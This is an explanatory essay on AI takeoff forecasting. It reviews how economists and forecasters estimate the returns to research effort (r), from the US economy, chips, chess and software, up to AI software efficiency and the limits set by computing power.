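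r is unlikely to stay constant. If it did, the threshold would matter a great deal over longer periods. If r instead falls as the loop gain does in Forethought's simulation, and the limit is 11 factors of ten away, an r of 1.1 drops below one after roughly a tenfold gain in efficiency, which takes about ten weeks in the worked example. A company that starts just above the threshold would therefore soon be below it, and its progress would look much like that of a company that started just below. A long acceleration requires r to start well above one and the limits of software to be far away.

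## What does the history of research say about returns?

No company has fully automated AI research, so economists and forecasters estimate r from fields where people did the research. Their central estimates range from about 0.3 for the American economy to about 5 for computer chips. For most fields of software, they fall between 0.8 and 3.5.

### Dividing one growth rate by another

When a technology and the research behind it have both grown steadily for a long time, r is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Erdil and colleagues apply this method to the United States between 1948 and 2014. They measure the output of research by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year and research effort by 5.15%, which gives an r of 0.27.

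Over the whole period, effort rose nearly thirty-fold, or almost five doublings, while productivity rose about 2.5-fold, or 1.3 doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about a quarter of a doubling in productivity.

The Jones law also implies that, to keep growth steady, effort has to rise by a factor of 2^(1/r) each time the technology doubles. At r = 0.27, that factor is about 13. In the fully automated model with fixed chips, effort only doubles each time the technology does, which is enough to keep growth steady if r is at least one.

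### Falling research productivity

The figures for American research effort come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020). The four economists tested an assumption in many growth models, that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. They collected data on the whole economy, computer chips, four crops (corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat), medicine and individual companies.

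They measured effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of such people the money could have hired. This treats spending on equipment as if it were spending on staff. It also gives less weight to less able researchers, if they earn less. Research productivity is the percentage growth of the technology divided by this number of researchers.

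In the 2017 working paper "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom, Jones and colleagues found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. They estimated that it had fallen 41-fold across the whole economy since the 1930s, or 5.1% a year. For chips, it fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8% a year. It fell about 5% a year for crop yields and for deaths from cancer and heart disease. Among individual companies, the decline averaged around 10% a year, and research productivity fell at more than 85% of the companies in the sample.

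These declines are compatible with very different values of r, even though they look alike. If a technology grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as effort rises, so a steep fall may only mean that an industry was hiring quickly. Finding β requires comparing the fall with the technology's growth. Bloom and colleagues assume no duplication penalty (λ = 1), so research productivity is proportional to A^(−β), and a 1% rise in A lowers it by β percent.

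The number of transistors on a chip grew by 35% a year while research productivity fell by 6.8% a year, so β for chips is about 0.19. For the whole economy, Bloom and colleagues' central estimate of β is 3.1. If λ is 1, r is 1/β, or about 5 for chips and 0.32 for the economy. The 0.32 differs slightly from the 0.27 above because Bloom and colleagues compare research productivity at the two ends of a longer period. If λ were 0.75, both values of β would be about a quarter lower and r would hardly change.

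### Why eighteen times the researchers is compatible with a high r

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Returns to the research behind it have diminished, but not steeply. Keeping up this pace took eighteen times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, which is about four doublings of effort for about twenty-one doublings in the number of transistors. To keep to two years, each doubling needed just 14% more researchers than the one before.

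The economy's research productivity fell more slowly than the chip industry's, but its r is far lower because the economy's productivity grew so little. By the same calculation, the economy needs 8.6 times the research effort each time its productivity doubles.

A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* makes a similar point against Bloom and colleagues. After 25 doublings, chips are 32 million times as dense, and the comment argues that it is unsurprising if going from 32 million to 64 million takes 25 times as many researchers as going from one to two. Both figures are somewhat higher than those in the paper, but the argument also works with the paper's figures.

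The value of r for chips also depends on whose research one counts. In their baseline, Bloom and colleagues add up spending by some forty chip companies and equipment makers, and use patents to estimate how much of a conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. Under their narrowest industry-wide definition, effort rose only 8-fold, which would make r about 7. Under their broadest, it rose 26-fold, which would make r about 4.6. If they count only Intel, effort rose 347-fold and r is about 2.5. Intel's effort grew from almost nothing, since it did just 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Erdil and colleagues warn of this problem in any young field, where the few people at the frontier multiply much faster than the wider group whose work they draw on. Every choice leaves r for chips well above one, but estimates for software are closer to one, so the same choice could determine whether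 they are above or below it.

### Disputes over whether ideas are harder to find

According to the blog Slate Star Codex, many people at a conference about the paper objected that Bloom and colleagues compare a percentage (the growth of transistor density) with an absolute number (of researchers). Comparing percentages with percentages, they argued, would make research on chips look as productive as ever. Michael Webb, one of the paper's authors, replied that a discovery naturally improves a technology by a percentage. For example, a material that makes room for 5% more transistors does so whether the chip had a hundred before or a million.

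The blog itself argues that we should expect steady growth from exponentially rising effort in any field. If growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers, a 25-fold increase since 1930 would have raised economic growth from 2% a year to 50%. This is a fair objection to treating the decline as a malfunction of modern science, but it doesn't affect r, since the Jones law predicts steady growth from exponentially rising effort at any positive β.

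An essay published by the OECD uses American corn yields to illustrate the disagreement. Between 1980 and 2008, agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 to 150. The growth rate therefore slowed from 1.5% to 1.0% a year. Ideas became harder to find by Bloom and colleagues' standard, which uses the growth rate, but not if progress is measured in bushels added per year.

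For a takeoff model, the two descriptions are equivalent. If constant effort brings constant absolute gains, then β is 1 and r equals λ. Corn would be at the threshold if researchers never duplicated each other's work, and below it if they did. The example also shows how the growth-ratio method can fail. Yields grew by a little over 1% a year while effort did not grow, so dividing yield growth by effort growth would make r infinite.

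Some participants at the conference thought the decline happens because the best people would enter a field anyway, so expanding it mostly adds competent researchers who discover little. If they are right, history understates r for AI, because a company can make every copy as good as its best AI researcher. Adjusting for wages should remove part of this effect, to the extent that pay reflects ability. Slate Star Codex attributes the decline mainly to researchers having made the easy discoveries first, which would also apply to AI researchers. It points out that the first modern discovery of a chemical element came from a man examining his own urine, while element 117 required a reactor, two accelerators and an international team.

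Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025), in *The Rising Returns to R&D*, dispute that research productivity has declined. They ask why companies would keep raising their research budgets if each researcher were achieving 8% to 10% less every year. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they find that a given percentage increase in a company's research now raises its output by more than it used to, and that the return on an extra dollar of research has doubled since the 1970s.

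They argue that the economy hasn't grown faster because companies' discoveries make rivals' products obsolete sooner. A phone maker that wins its competitors' customers with a better phone earns a high return, but part of its gain is the competitors' loss. Companies can therefore earn high returns even if r is low for the economy. Takeoff models depend on how much research advances the technology, and a company's revenue is a poor measure of that. Still, the finding makes it harder to argue that corporate researchers have simply become worse at finding useful ideas.

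### Why simple ratios and regressions mislead

Dividing growth rates is accurate only if both rates have been steady for long enough. Otherwise, it means attributing all the progress to growth in effort, even the progress that a team of constant size would have made. The error is largest where effort grew slowly, as in the corn example.

Measuring effort is a problem for every method. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light, which has fallen enormously, but could not work out which research to count, because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and came from different fields. Output can be just as uncertain. Erdil and colleagues cite one estimate that China's productivity grew by 3.6% a year between 1978 and 2004 and another that it hardly grew at all, mainly because the two used different figures for the size of China's economy in 1978.

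An alternative to a simple ratio is to regress each year's growth on research effort and the level of technology. This can estimate λ and β separately only if effort and technology don't move closely together. They usually do, which makes the effect of more researchers impossible to distinguish from the effect of harder ideas. In the American data, the correlation between the two series is 0.974, so 67 years of data contain about as much information on the separate values of λ and β as three independent observations would. The regression also fails when output falls, as American productivity did between 1976 and 1983, because it uses the logarithm of the growth rate, which is undefined for negative numbers.

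Erdil and colleagues instead add chance to the Jones law. In their version, A^β moves partly at random instead of rising in exact proportion to the research done, and research effort determines how fast the process runs. Doubling effort makes it run 2^λ times as fast, so expected progress and random variation both build up sooner. They then estimate λ, β and the size of the random movements by searching for the values that make the actual history most probable. This method can handle bad years and sudden breakthroughs, and it gives a measure of how uncertain the estimates are.

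For the American economy, it gives an r of 0.25, close to the simple ratio. But Erdil and colleagues cannot rule out that λ is zero, which would mean that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measure it, had no effect on productivity. When they refitted the model to 100 artificial versions of the data, λ came out negative in six. Assuming that λ is positive makes the estimate quite precise, with a standard error of 0.06. That assumption is reasonable, since research presumably has some effect, but it does not come from the data. The reliability of the low r for the economy therefore depends on how well research effort was measured.

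### Computer chess

Chess has much better data, because the developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, have recorded their progress in detail since 2013. Erdil and colleagues measure output by how much less computing time a new version needs to play as well as an old one. They calculate this from the program's Elo rating, using a known relationship in which a gain of 99 points is worth a doubling of speed. They measure effort by counting the tests that developers run each day to check whether a proposed change makes the program stronger. This gave them about 255 measurements of output and daily figures for effort.

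The estimates are 0.39 for λ, 0.48 for β and 0.83 for r, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. The 90% interval for r is about 0.58 to 1.07, so r is probably below one but could be slightly above it. To keep a steady pace, developers would have to run 2.3 times as many tests after each doubling of efficiency.

The simple ratio puts r at 2.4, almost three times the statistical estimate, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year while the number of tests grew by 23%. If r is 0.83, a 23% rise in testing each year can sustain only 19% growth in efficiency. Much of the progress would then have come from the testing that developers were already doing while easier improvements remained. Efficiency also jumped in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to evaluate positions. The statistical model can treat part of that jump as luck, whereas the ratio attributes all of it to extra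 testing.

Unlike in the American data, effort has a detectable effect here. If it had none, a relationship this strong would appear by chance about 0.4% of the time. Erdil and colleagues also fitted versions of the model with and without research effort to the first 80% of the data, then used them to predict the rest. The version with effort assigned the later data about 16 times the probability that the other version did. They consider this weaker evidence than they would like. Developers may run more tests when they have promising ideas, so some of the progress may have caused the testing. The analysis does not correct for this.

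Chess is also a limited guide to returns in an automated AI lab because the two increase different kinds of effort. Stockfish's developers ran more experiments, whereas an AI workforce with a fixed supply of chips mainly adds more thinking. The lab's returns would be lower than in chess if thinking helps less than experiments do, but might be higher if AI researchers could get much more out of each test.

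### Four fields with one measurement each

For four other fields of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. In computer vision, the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. In reinforcement learning, the amount of experience a system needed halved every eleven months between 2015 and 2019. SAT solvers, which determine whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, doubled in efficiency about every two years. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of constraints, took more than six years to double in efficiency. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort in each field by the number of people who published papers on it.

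One measurement is too little for the method used on chess, so these estimates use Bayesian inference, which starts from a range of plausible values and narrows it with whatever data there are. The starting 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37, centred on one. Adding the single measurement gave central estimates of 1.44 for computer vision, 1.58 for reinforcement learning, 3.54 for SAT solvers and 1.08 for linear programming.

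These estimates are all lower than the simple ratios, though only slightly in vision and reinforcement learning. That closeness is weak evidence that the ratios were right, because the estimates rely almost entirely on the growth rates. The method also left λ and β almost unconstrained. In computer vision, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.2 to 4, so we cannot tell from these data how quickly a spurt would fade.

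The high figure for SAT solvers, which seems to be the strongest evidence for returns above one, has the weakest basis. Erdil and colleagues inferred the two-year doubling time from Moore's law and a statement in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware. The number of authors also grew by only about 8% a year, and the ratio is unreliable when research effort grows slowly. In computer vision, by contrast, the number of authors nearly doubled every year.

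### From past software to future AI

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, Forethought, 2025) uses these results to estimate r for AI software. It defines r as the number of times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. If effort has been growing exponentially for a long time, cumulative effort grows at the same rate as annual effort, so both definitions give the same r. The cumulative definition also makes sense when effort is constant, because the total still rises.

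They give most weight to computer vision, which they consider the closest of these fields to frontier AI. They add that unpublished early work by Epoch AI suggested an r at least as high for language models. As an outside check, they look at algorithms of all kinds. The typical family became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the numbers of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which gives an r of about 4. They advise treating that figure with particular caution.

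Eth and Davidson then adjust r upward for two reasons. First, most of the data cover only training efficiency. Developers also improve models after training, for example by fine-tuning them or giving them better tools, and these gains multiply with those from training. Eth and Davidson think that including them could raise r by up to a factor of two. Second, software research produces abilities that no earlier system had, which efficiency figures mostly miss. Including these might double r again. Together, the full adjustments would raise the vision estimate from 1.4 to 5.6. Eth and Davidson's best guess for r is about 1 to 4, so it includes only part of the adjustments.

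Both factors of two are guesses. Counting more kinds of progress raises r only if the additional research grew no faster than the research already counted. If work on improving models after training grew from almost nothing, as Intel's research did, adding it would raise the measured growth of both effort and output.

Past software progress came partly from the extra experiments that growing computing power allowed. Each new scale of computing may also have made possible some easy discoveries that nobody could have made before. A lab with a fixed stock of chips would have neither advantage, so Eth and Davidson lower their range to about 0.5 to 2. The lower values apply if progress requires large experiments.

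They calculate that even with r at 0.7, software would improve about thirty-fold within ten months of automation if the first doubling took one month. They compare this very roughly with the recent yearly improvement in the best AI systems, which was partly due to more chips and larger budgets.

### The estimates side by side

The table lists these values alongside those Davidson and Houlden used in their simulation. The figures for the economy and chips use Bloom and colleagues' data, and those for the five fields of software come from Erdil and colleagues. The rows for AI software give Eth and Davidson's ranges.

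| Field | r, with range | What counts as output | What counts as research effort | Does the range include one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy, original estimate | 0.32 | Total factor productivity | Research spending divided by skilled wages | – |
| US economy, statistical estimate | 0.25 (0.16–0.34, if λ is positive) | Same | Same | No, it is below |
| Computer chips | about 5 (2.5–7) | Transistors per chip | Chip companies' research spending divided by skilled wages | No, it is above |
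| Computer chess | 0.83 (0.58–1.07) | Computing time saved at equal strength | Tests of proposed changes | Yes |
| Computer vision | 1.44 (0.82–2.42) | Computing power saved in training | Authors of papers | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 (0.46–3.67) | Reduction in the experience needed | Authors of papers | Yes |
| SAT solvers | 3.54 (1.28–6.90) | Efficiency in solving logical problems | Authors of papers | No, it is above |
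| Linear programming | 1.08 (0.25–3.10) | Efficiency in solving planning problems | Authors of papers | Yes |
| AI software, chips growing | about 1–4 | Efficiency and new abilities | All software research to date | At its lower end |
| AI software, chips fixed | about 0.5–2 | Same | Same | Yes |
| Davidson and Houlden's simulation | 1.2 (0.4–3.6) | Software efficiency | AI research labour, chips fixed | Yes |

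(The ranges for the five fields of software and for the statistical estimate of the economy are 90% intervals. The range for chips reflects different ways of counting research, and the last three rows are their authors' judgments. Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 is a loop gain, so it already allows for experiments that a larger AI workforce cannot speed up.)

Four of the five software intervals include 1. The exception is SAT solvers, whose doubling time was inferred. Three of the five central estimates are between 0.8 and 1.5. Later estimates are similar, and include Ho and Whitfill's 1.26 and 1.89, which have their own data problems, and Tadepalli's 1.07.

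People who draw different conclusions from these figures mostly disagree about which field to trust. Epoch AI gives most weight to chess because it has the best data, and considers it weak evidence against runaway growth. Eth and Davidson rely most on vision because it most resembles modern AI, and conclude that runaway growth is quite plausible. The chess estimate is the only one of the five that the data could have contradicted, which is a good reason to take it seriously. But developers improve chess programs through small, quickly tested changes, so chess is an odd stand-in for the work of a frontier AI lab. The vision estimate is more relevant, but a slightly different count of researchers could move it below one. If the number of effective researchers had grown 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.9-fold, the simple ratio for vision would be 1.0 instead of 1.45.

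The US economy is a poor guide to AI software because total factor productivity combines thousands of technologies, so doubling it is a far larger achievement than doubling the efficiency of one program. Chips are a better comparison in that respect, and their r stayed well above one through twenty doublings. But software may behave differently, as it has in the one field of software with a detailed history.

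## How far can the estimates for AI software be trusted?

Most estimates of r for AI software divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Both rates are hard to measure, and many estimates are close enough to the threshold of one that a modest error in either rate could move them across it.

### How fast has software improved?

In 2024 Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared 231 language models and estimated that the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen about 3-fold a year since 2012. Most later estimates are higher. Ho collects them in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) and gives his own best guess as 10-fold a year, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold.

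The table shows what these rates imply for r if research effort grows 2.3-fold a year (a growth rate of 0.85), as OpenAI's staff has since late 2022.

| Yearly gain in software efficiency | Growth rate | r |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.69 | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.10 | 1.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.79 | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.7 |
| 50-fold | 3.91 | 4.6 |

With effort growing at this rate, r is above one if efficiency rises more than 2.3-fold a year. The 3-fold estimate is only slightly above that, and its 95% interval runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold, so r could be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.9. In Tadepalli's simulations, the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether a software intelligence explosion happens, more than all the other inputs together. An explosion happens in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

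The estimates vary so much partly because there are few models to compare. One method is to find models that reach the same score with less and less computing power. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that pace continued for a year, efficiency would rise 244-million-fold, which is implausible.

The main alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates performance to computing power and date. Ho's 2024 study did this, but it assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption could make the estimate much too high or too low, and that true growth might be up to nine times slower than estimated. Ho considers this criticism potentially devastating for his result.

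Several published rates of software progress are between 3-fold and 4-fold a year, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that three of them agree only by coincidence, since two concern the cost of training a model and the third concerns the cost of running one. Tadepalli considers running costs the better measure for takeoff, because they determine how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run. The available estimate for running costs, inferred from the prices of open models, is 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. That range alone allows an r between 0.5 and 2.2.

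The training estimates may be too low, since none of them fully includes improvements made after the main training run. They may also be too high, because developers tune models to do well on the benchmarks that researchers use to measure progress.

Ho also finds a rate of 10-fold a year puzzling because DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-2 have fairly similar designs. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. He thinks part of the explanation is that some methods save more computing power as training runs get larger and that training data has improved.

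### Methods that work best at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested where the gains came from by removing improvements made over the previous decade from a modern transformer and measuring how much more computing power it then needed. In small training runs, the improvements tested reduced the computing power needed by less than 10-fold. Ho's 2024 study had estimated a total gain of 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

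They then trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, from about 6-fold at 10^15 arithmetic operations to 26-fold at 3×10^16. Extrapolating to the largest training runs of 2023 gives 352-fold. A better balance between model size and the amount of data adds another 3.7-fold at that scale, and everything else they tested adds 2.6-fold.

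Together, these gains multiply to about 3,360-fold over eleven years, or 2.1-fold a year. Measured in doublings, 88% of the total comes from the two changes that depend on scale. For a training run of 10^16 operations, the total gain may have been only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement Moore's law would bring to hardware in ten years.

With effort growing 2.3-fold a year, a rate of 2.1-fold a year gives an r of 0.87. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the paper's rates as 1.5-fold a year for small training runs and 2.5-fold for the largest, which would give r values of 0.5 and 1.1.

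The finding also raises doubts about what the higher rates measure. Suppose a company adopts a transformer with a "mixture of experts", a variant that uses only part of the network for each word, and then makes its training runs larger every year without changing the design. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the model's efficiency would rise by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but would not rise at all relative to an ordinary transformer. A researcher who used the LSTM as the baseline would record rapid software progress even though the company had not changed its design.

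Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case that shows how badly this could distort r. In their example, capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of software and T is training compute. Economists usually measure software progress by dividing capability by training compute. Once A is larger than T, better software adds nothing to capability, and this measure equals T. If training runs grew 4.5-fold a year while researchers discovered nothing, measured software would still improve 4.5-fold a year. Dividing by staff growth would then give an r of 1.8, even though extra research was achieving nothing. If training runs stopped growing, the measured progress would stop too.

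Real improvements are less extreme, since the transformer already beat the LSTM in small training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses figures from an earlier version of Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate how much efficiency would have improved with fixed computing power. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold at the growing scale of the largest training runs, but only 155-fold for a training run of 10^18 operations. With fixed computing power, efficiency therefore doubled about every 13 months instead of about every 7, which lowers r from 1.4 to 0.75. Almost all of the 155-fold gain came from the switch to transformers.

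These results depend on a long extrapolation. The experiments with LSTMs used less than 10^17 operations, about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power in the largest runs of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the LSTMs might have scaled better with more careful tuning. They took the effect of better data from other studies and did not cover anything invented after 2023. But the direction of the result seems fairly robust, because the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain if the measured difference in scaling between the two designs is wrong by 25% either way.

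Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power, whether from energy, chip supply or regulation, could slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because researchers would find it harder to recognise methods that help only at large scale.

The main reply is that researchers favoured large-scale methods because they expected more chips every year. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers short of chips couldn't have tested such methods even if they had thought of them, and that university labs already do some work on making better use of small training runs. Ho suspects that large gains of this kind are hard to find, since otherwise someone would have found them.

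One figure in Cunningham and colleagues' paper supports the more optimistic view. Between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training time needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or 2.5 a year, though this is a fixed and modest target. None of the gain came from the switch to transformers, because GPT-2 was already one. This rate of progress would put r at about 1.1.

Forethought points out that scale-dependence could even make an explosion more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of improvement possible, a company that automates research with far more chips than companies have today may find many methods that nobody can discover now. In that case, the past record is a poor guide, whether the r estimated from it is high or low.

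### How much of the progress is better data?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. His main example is Qwen3, which performs far better than the older Llama 2 despite having a nearly identical design. Early language models learned from barely sorted web pages. Newer ones also learn from exercises in mathematics and coding that resemble the tests they will face, and companies pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers.

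Millidge says his view rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. He proposes testing it by training old and new model designs on both old and new data, with the same computing power each time.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran a test much like this. They chose one published training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. They then trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Moving from the 2019 to the 2025 data cut the computing power needed for a given score 12-fold, while moving from the 2019 to the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold.

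Changing both together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold, so the two kinds of improvement seem to overlap when measured in computing power. The 15-fold gain is also far below the 700-fold gain in reaching GPT-2's level over almost the same period. The studies measured performance differently, which evidently has a large effect on the estimates. At 1.57-fold a year, r would be only about 0.5.

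The experiment is good evidence that data mattered more than recipes for small models, but weaker evidence about the largest ones. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity, so a developer has to choose its data carefully, whereas a large model can learn from almost everything. Many improvements to recipes also prevent large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments don't measure. The experiment also leaves out training after the main run, which has produced much of the recent progress.

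If data does explain most of the gains, the usual estimates of r leave out some of the effort that produced them, because a company's staff count excludes the experts who write training material for outside suppliers. Two of these suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around a billion dollars in 2025. Millidge thinks it plausible that spending on such data grows 3- to 4-fold a year. Counting this spending would lower r, though perhaps not by much. If it made up a quarter of research effort and grew 3.5-fold a year, r at the 3-fold rate of software progress would fall from 1.3 to 1.2.

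Whether AI researchers could keep improving the data themselves matters more for takeoff. Most of the datasets in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much better a selection can get. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think filtering web data gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about the tasks and simulated workplaces that companies use in later training, because AI systems could help design them.

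Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote, notes that much of the past work on data is easy to automate, since a researcher can train a model on each version of a dataset and compare the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers stronger objections, such as the claim that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job. It concludes that a shortage of data would slow an explosion but probably wouldn't stop it from accelerating.

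Some of the measured gains would not help a company at the frontier. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, but a company that already has the best model has nothing better to imitate. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities and took 3% as much computing power to train. This looks like a thirty-fold gain in efficiency if one ignores the computing power used to train the larger model.

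### How much research went in?

The amount of research effort is uncertain too. The table keeps software progress at 3-fold a year and varies only the measure of effort.

| Measure of research effort | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 |
| Staff at leading companies, adjusted for quality | 2-fold | 1.6 |
| OpenAI's staff | 2.3-fold | 1.3 |
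| Staff at leading companies, high estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
| OpenAI's staff and computing power combined | 3.2-fold | 0.96 |

The first row uses a sector-wide growth rate that Tadepalli mentions but does not adopt. That rate would be the right measure if leading companies got most of their ideas from a wide community of researchers. If outside ideas rarely work at the scale of a company's models, growth in its own staff is the better measure. The right rate is probably between the two, which would make r higher than an estimate based only on the company's own staff.

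A headcount also treats every employee as equally useful. Cunningham and colleagues note that published figures include employees who do no research. If sales staff grew faster than research staff, research effort grew more slowly than the total headcount. The same is true if the average quality of staff fell. The second row uses Greenblatt's judgment that tripling the staff was equivalent to only doubling it at constant quality, which raises r from 1.0 to 1.6.

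Leaving out experiment compute has the opposite bias and makes r too high, because some of the progress attributed to added researchers came from extra experiments. On Ho and Whitfill's combined measure, which puts two-thirds of the weight on computing power, OpenAI's effort grew at a rate of 1.15, compared with 0.85 by staff count, so using staff count alone inflates r by about a third. The same correction would lower Tadepalli's central estimate, which also counts only labour, from 1.07 to 0.80.

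The weights come from OpenAI's 2024 budget, which had $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute's share is 59%. Ho and Whitfill get about 75% when they count only research staff and include stock paid to employees and a broader set of research costs. They use the average of the two shares. The choice of share hardly affects r, which is 0.99 with the lower share and 0.93 with the higher one. It affects the loop gain, r times labour's weight, much more: the gain falls from 0.40 to 0.23.

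Including computing power also offsets much of the effect of faster software progress. At Ho's best guess of 10-fold a year, r is 2.0 and the loop gain is about 0.66. With these weights, software would have to improve about 33-fold a year for the loop gain to reach one, which is towards the top of Ho's 80% range.

Ho points out that no existing model of a software explosion counts larger training runs as a source of measured software progress. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, part of the 3-fold yearly gain came from running known methods at greater scale, and counting the chips used for experiments does not correct for that.

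The two growth rates also come from different periods. The 3-fold estimate covers 2012 to 2023, while the staff figures start in late 2022, just as the leading companies began to expand rapidly. If software progress sped up as well, dividing the older software rate by the newer staff growth rate gives a ratio that is too low.

### Ho and Whitfill's estimates and the experiments they want

In their essay, Ho and Whitfill give estimates of r that look more precise, then explain why readers shouldn't rely on them. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field and combined it with a single average rate of software progress, using the same Bayesian method as Erdil and colleagues. They estimated r at 1.89 for language models (90% interval 1.07 to 3.21) and 1.26 for computer vision (90% interval 0.73 to 2.09). Taken at face value, these results make it at least 95%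 likely that r is above one for language models.

They distrust the measure of effort because ideas move between fields. Transformers rely on residual connections, a way of passing information around layers of a network, which owe much to research on computer vision. A count of papers on language leaves out that research, but adding all vision papers would bring in many that have nothing to do with language models. Counting one company's staff and chips leaves out the academic research the company draws on. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at the leading companies, so including it would raise r.

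The measure of output is no better, because Ho and Whitfill had only an average rate of progress. They had to assume that progress was steady, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up. Some fitted values are also hard to believe. Earlier work with this method estimated λ to be above one, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. Ho and Whitfill hope that the ratio λ/β is more reliable than either exponent.

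They raise another objection, which better data on the past would not answer. Jones wrote his equation for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Full automation might multiply that effort many times within a few years, and the same exponents might not apply. Like Trammell, they also object that the equation sets no limit on how much extra researchers can speed up research. They are unsure how r would change if the equation measured intelligence instead of counting researchers. More intelligent researchers might raise r. But if research aims at intelligence, its output may have grown more slowly than the efficiency figures suggest, which would lower r.

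Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments to find out how much software progress comes from data, and whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. They also suggest giving researchers randomly chosen amounts of computing power and comparing how much each group discovers. This last experiment would come closest to measuring what a lab could achieve without more chips, because the amount of computing power would not depend on how promising a team's ideas looked beforehand.

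Patel and Han have since run a small-scale experiment on data. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison of LSTMs and transformers addresses the question about scale, but only for methods researchers had already found. Neither experiment varied the amount of research effort, so neither measured r directly.

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed the randomised experiment as missing evidence. They would vary research labour as well as computing power, but they warn that this would be expensive. A company could reduce the cost by using AI researchers instead of people. It could spend even less by asking its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, with twice the computing power, and with both.

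## Do shortages of computing power or human labour push returns below one?

If research needs experiments that thinking can't replace, or tasks that only people can do, then labour's weight in research (α) falls as AI labour becomes plentiful, and so does the loop gain (α·r). An r of two or three might then be enough to start an acceleration but not to sustain it.

### Substitutes and complements

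Two inputs are substitutes if plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it doesn't. In a bakery, gas ovens and electric ovens are substitutes. Bakers and ovens are complements, because once every oven is full, another baker adds no bread. Economists describe both cases, and everything in between, with the constant-elasticity formula. With L for research labour and C for experiment compute, research effort is:

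E = [α·L^ρ + (1−α)·C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The exponent ρ (rho) determines how well labour and computing power can replace each other. At ρ = 1, effort is a weighted sum of the two, so enough labour can make up for any shortage of computing power. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes L^α · C^(1−α), the version used for the steady pace and Forethought's estimates. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and as ρ approaches minus infinity, effort depends only on the scarcer one.

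Many papers instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, a cost-minimising company will use σ% more computing power per researcher. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above one and complements when it is below one.

Suppose that α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, which makes σ 0.83, and that experiment compute stays at 1 while labour grows.

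| Research labour | Effort if ρ = −0.2 | Effort if ρ = 0 | Labour's effective weight if ρ = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 | 10.4 | 31.6 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 23.6 | 1,000 | 0.06 |
| No limit | 32 | no limit | 0 |

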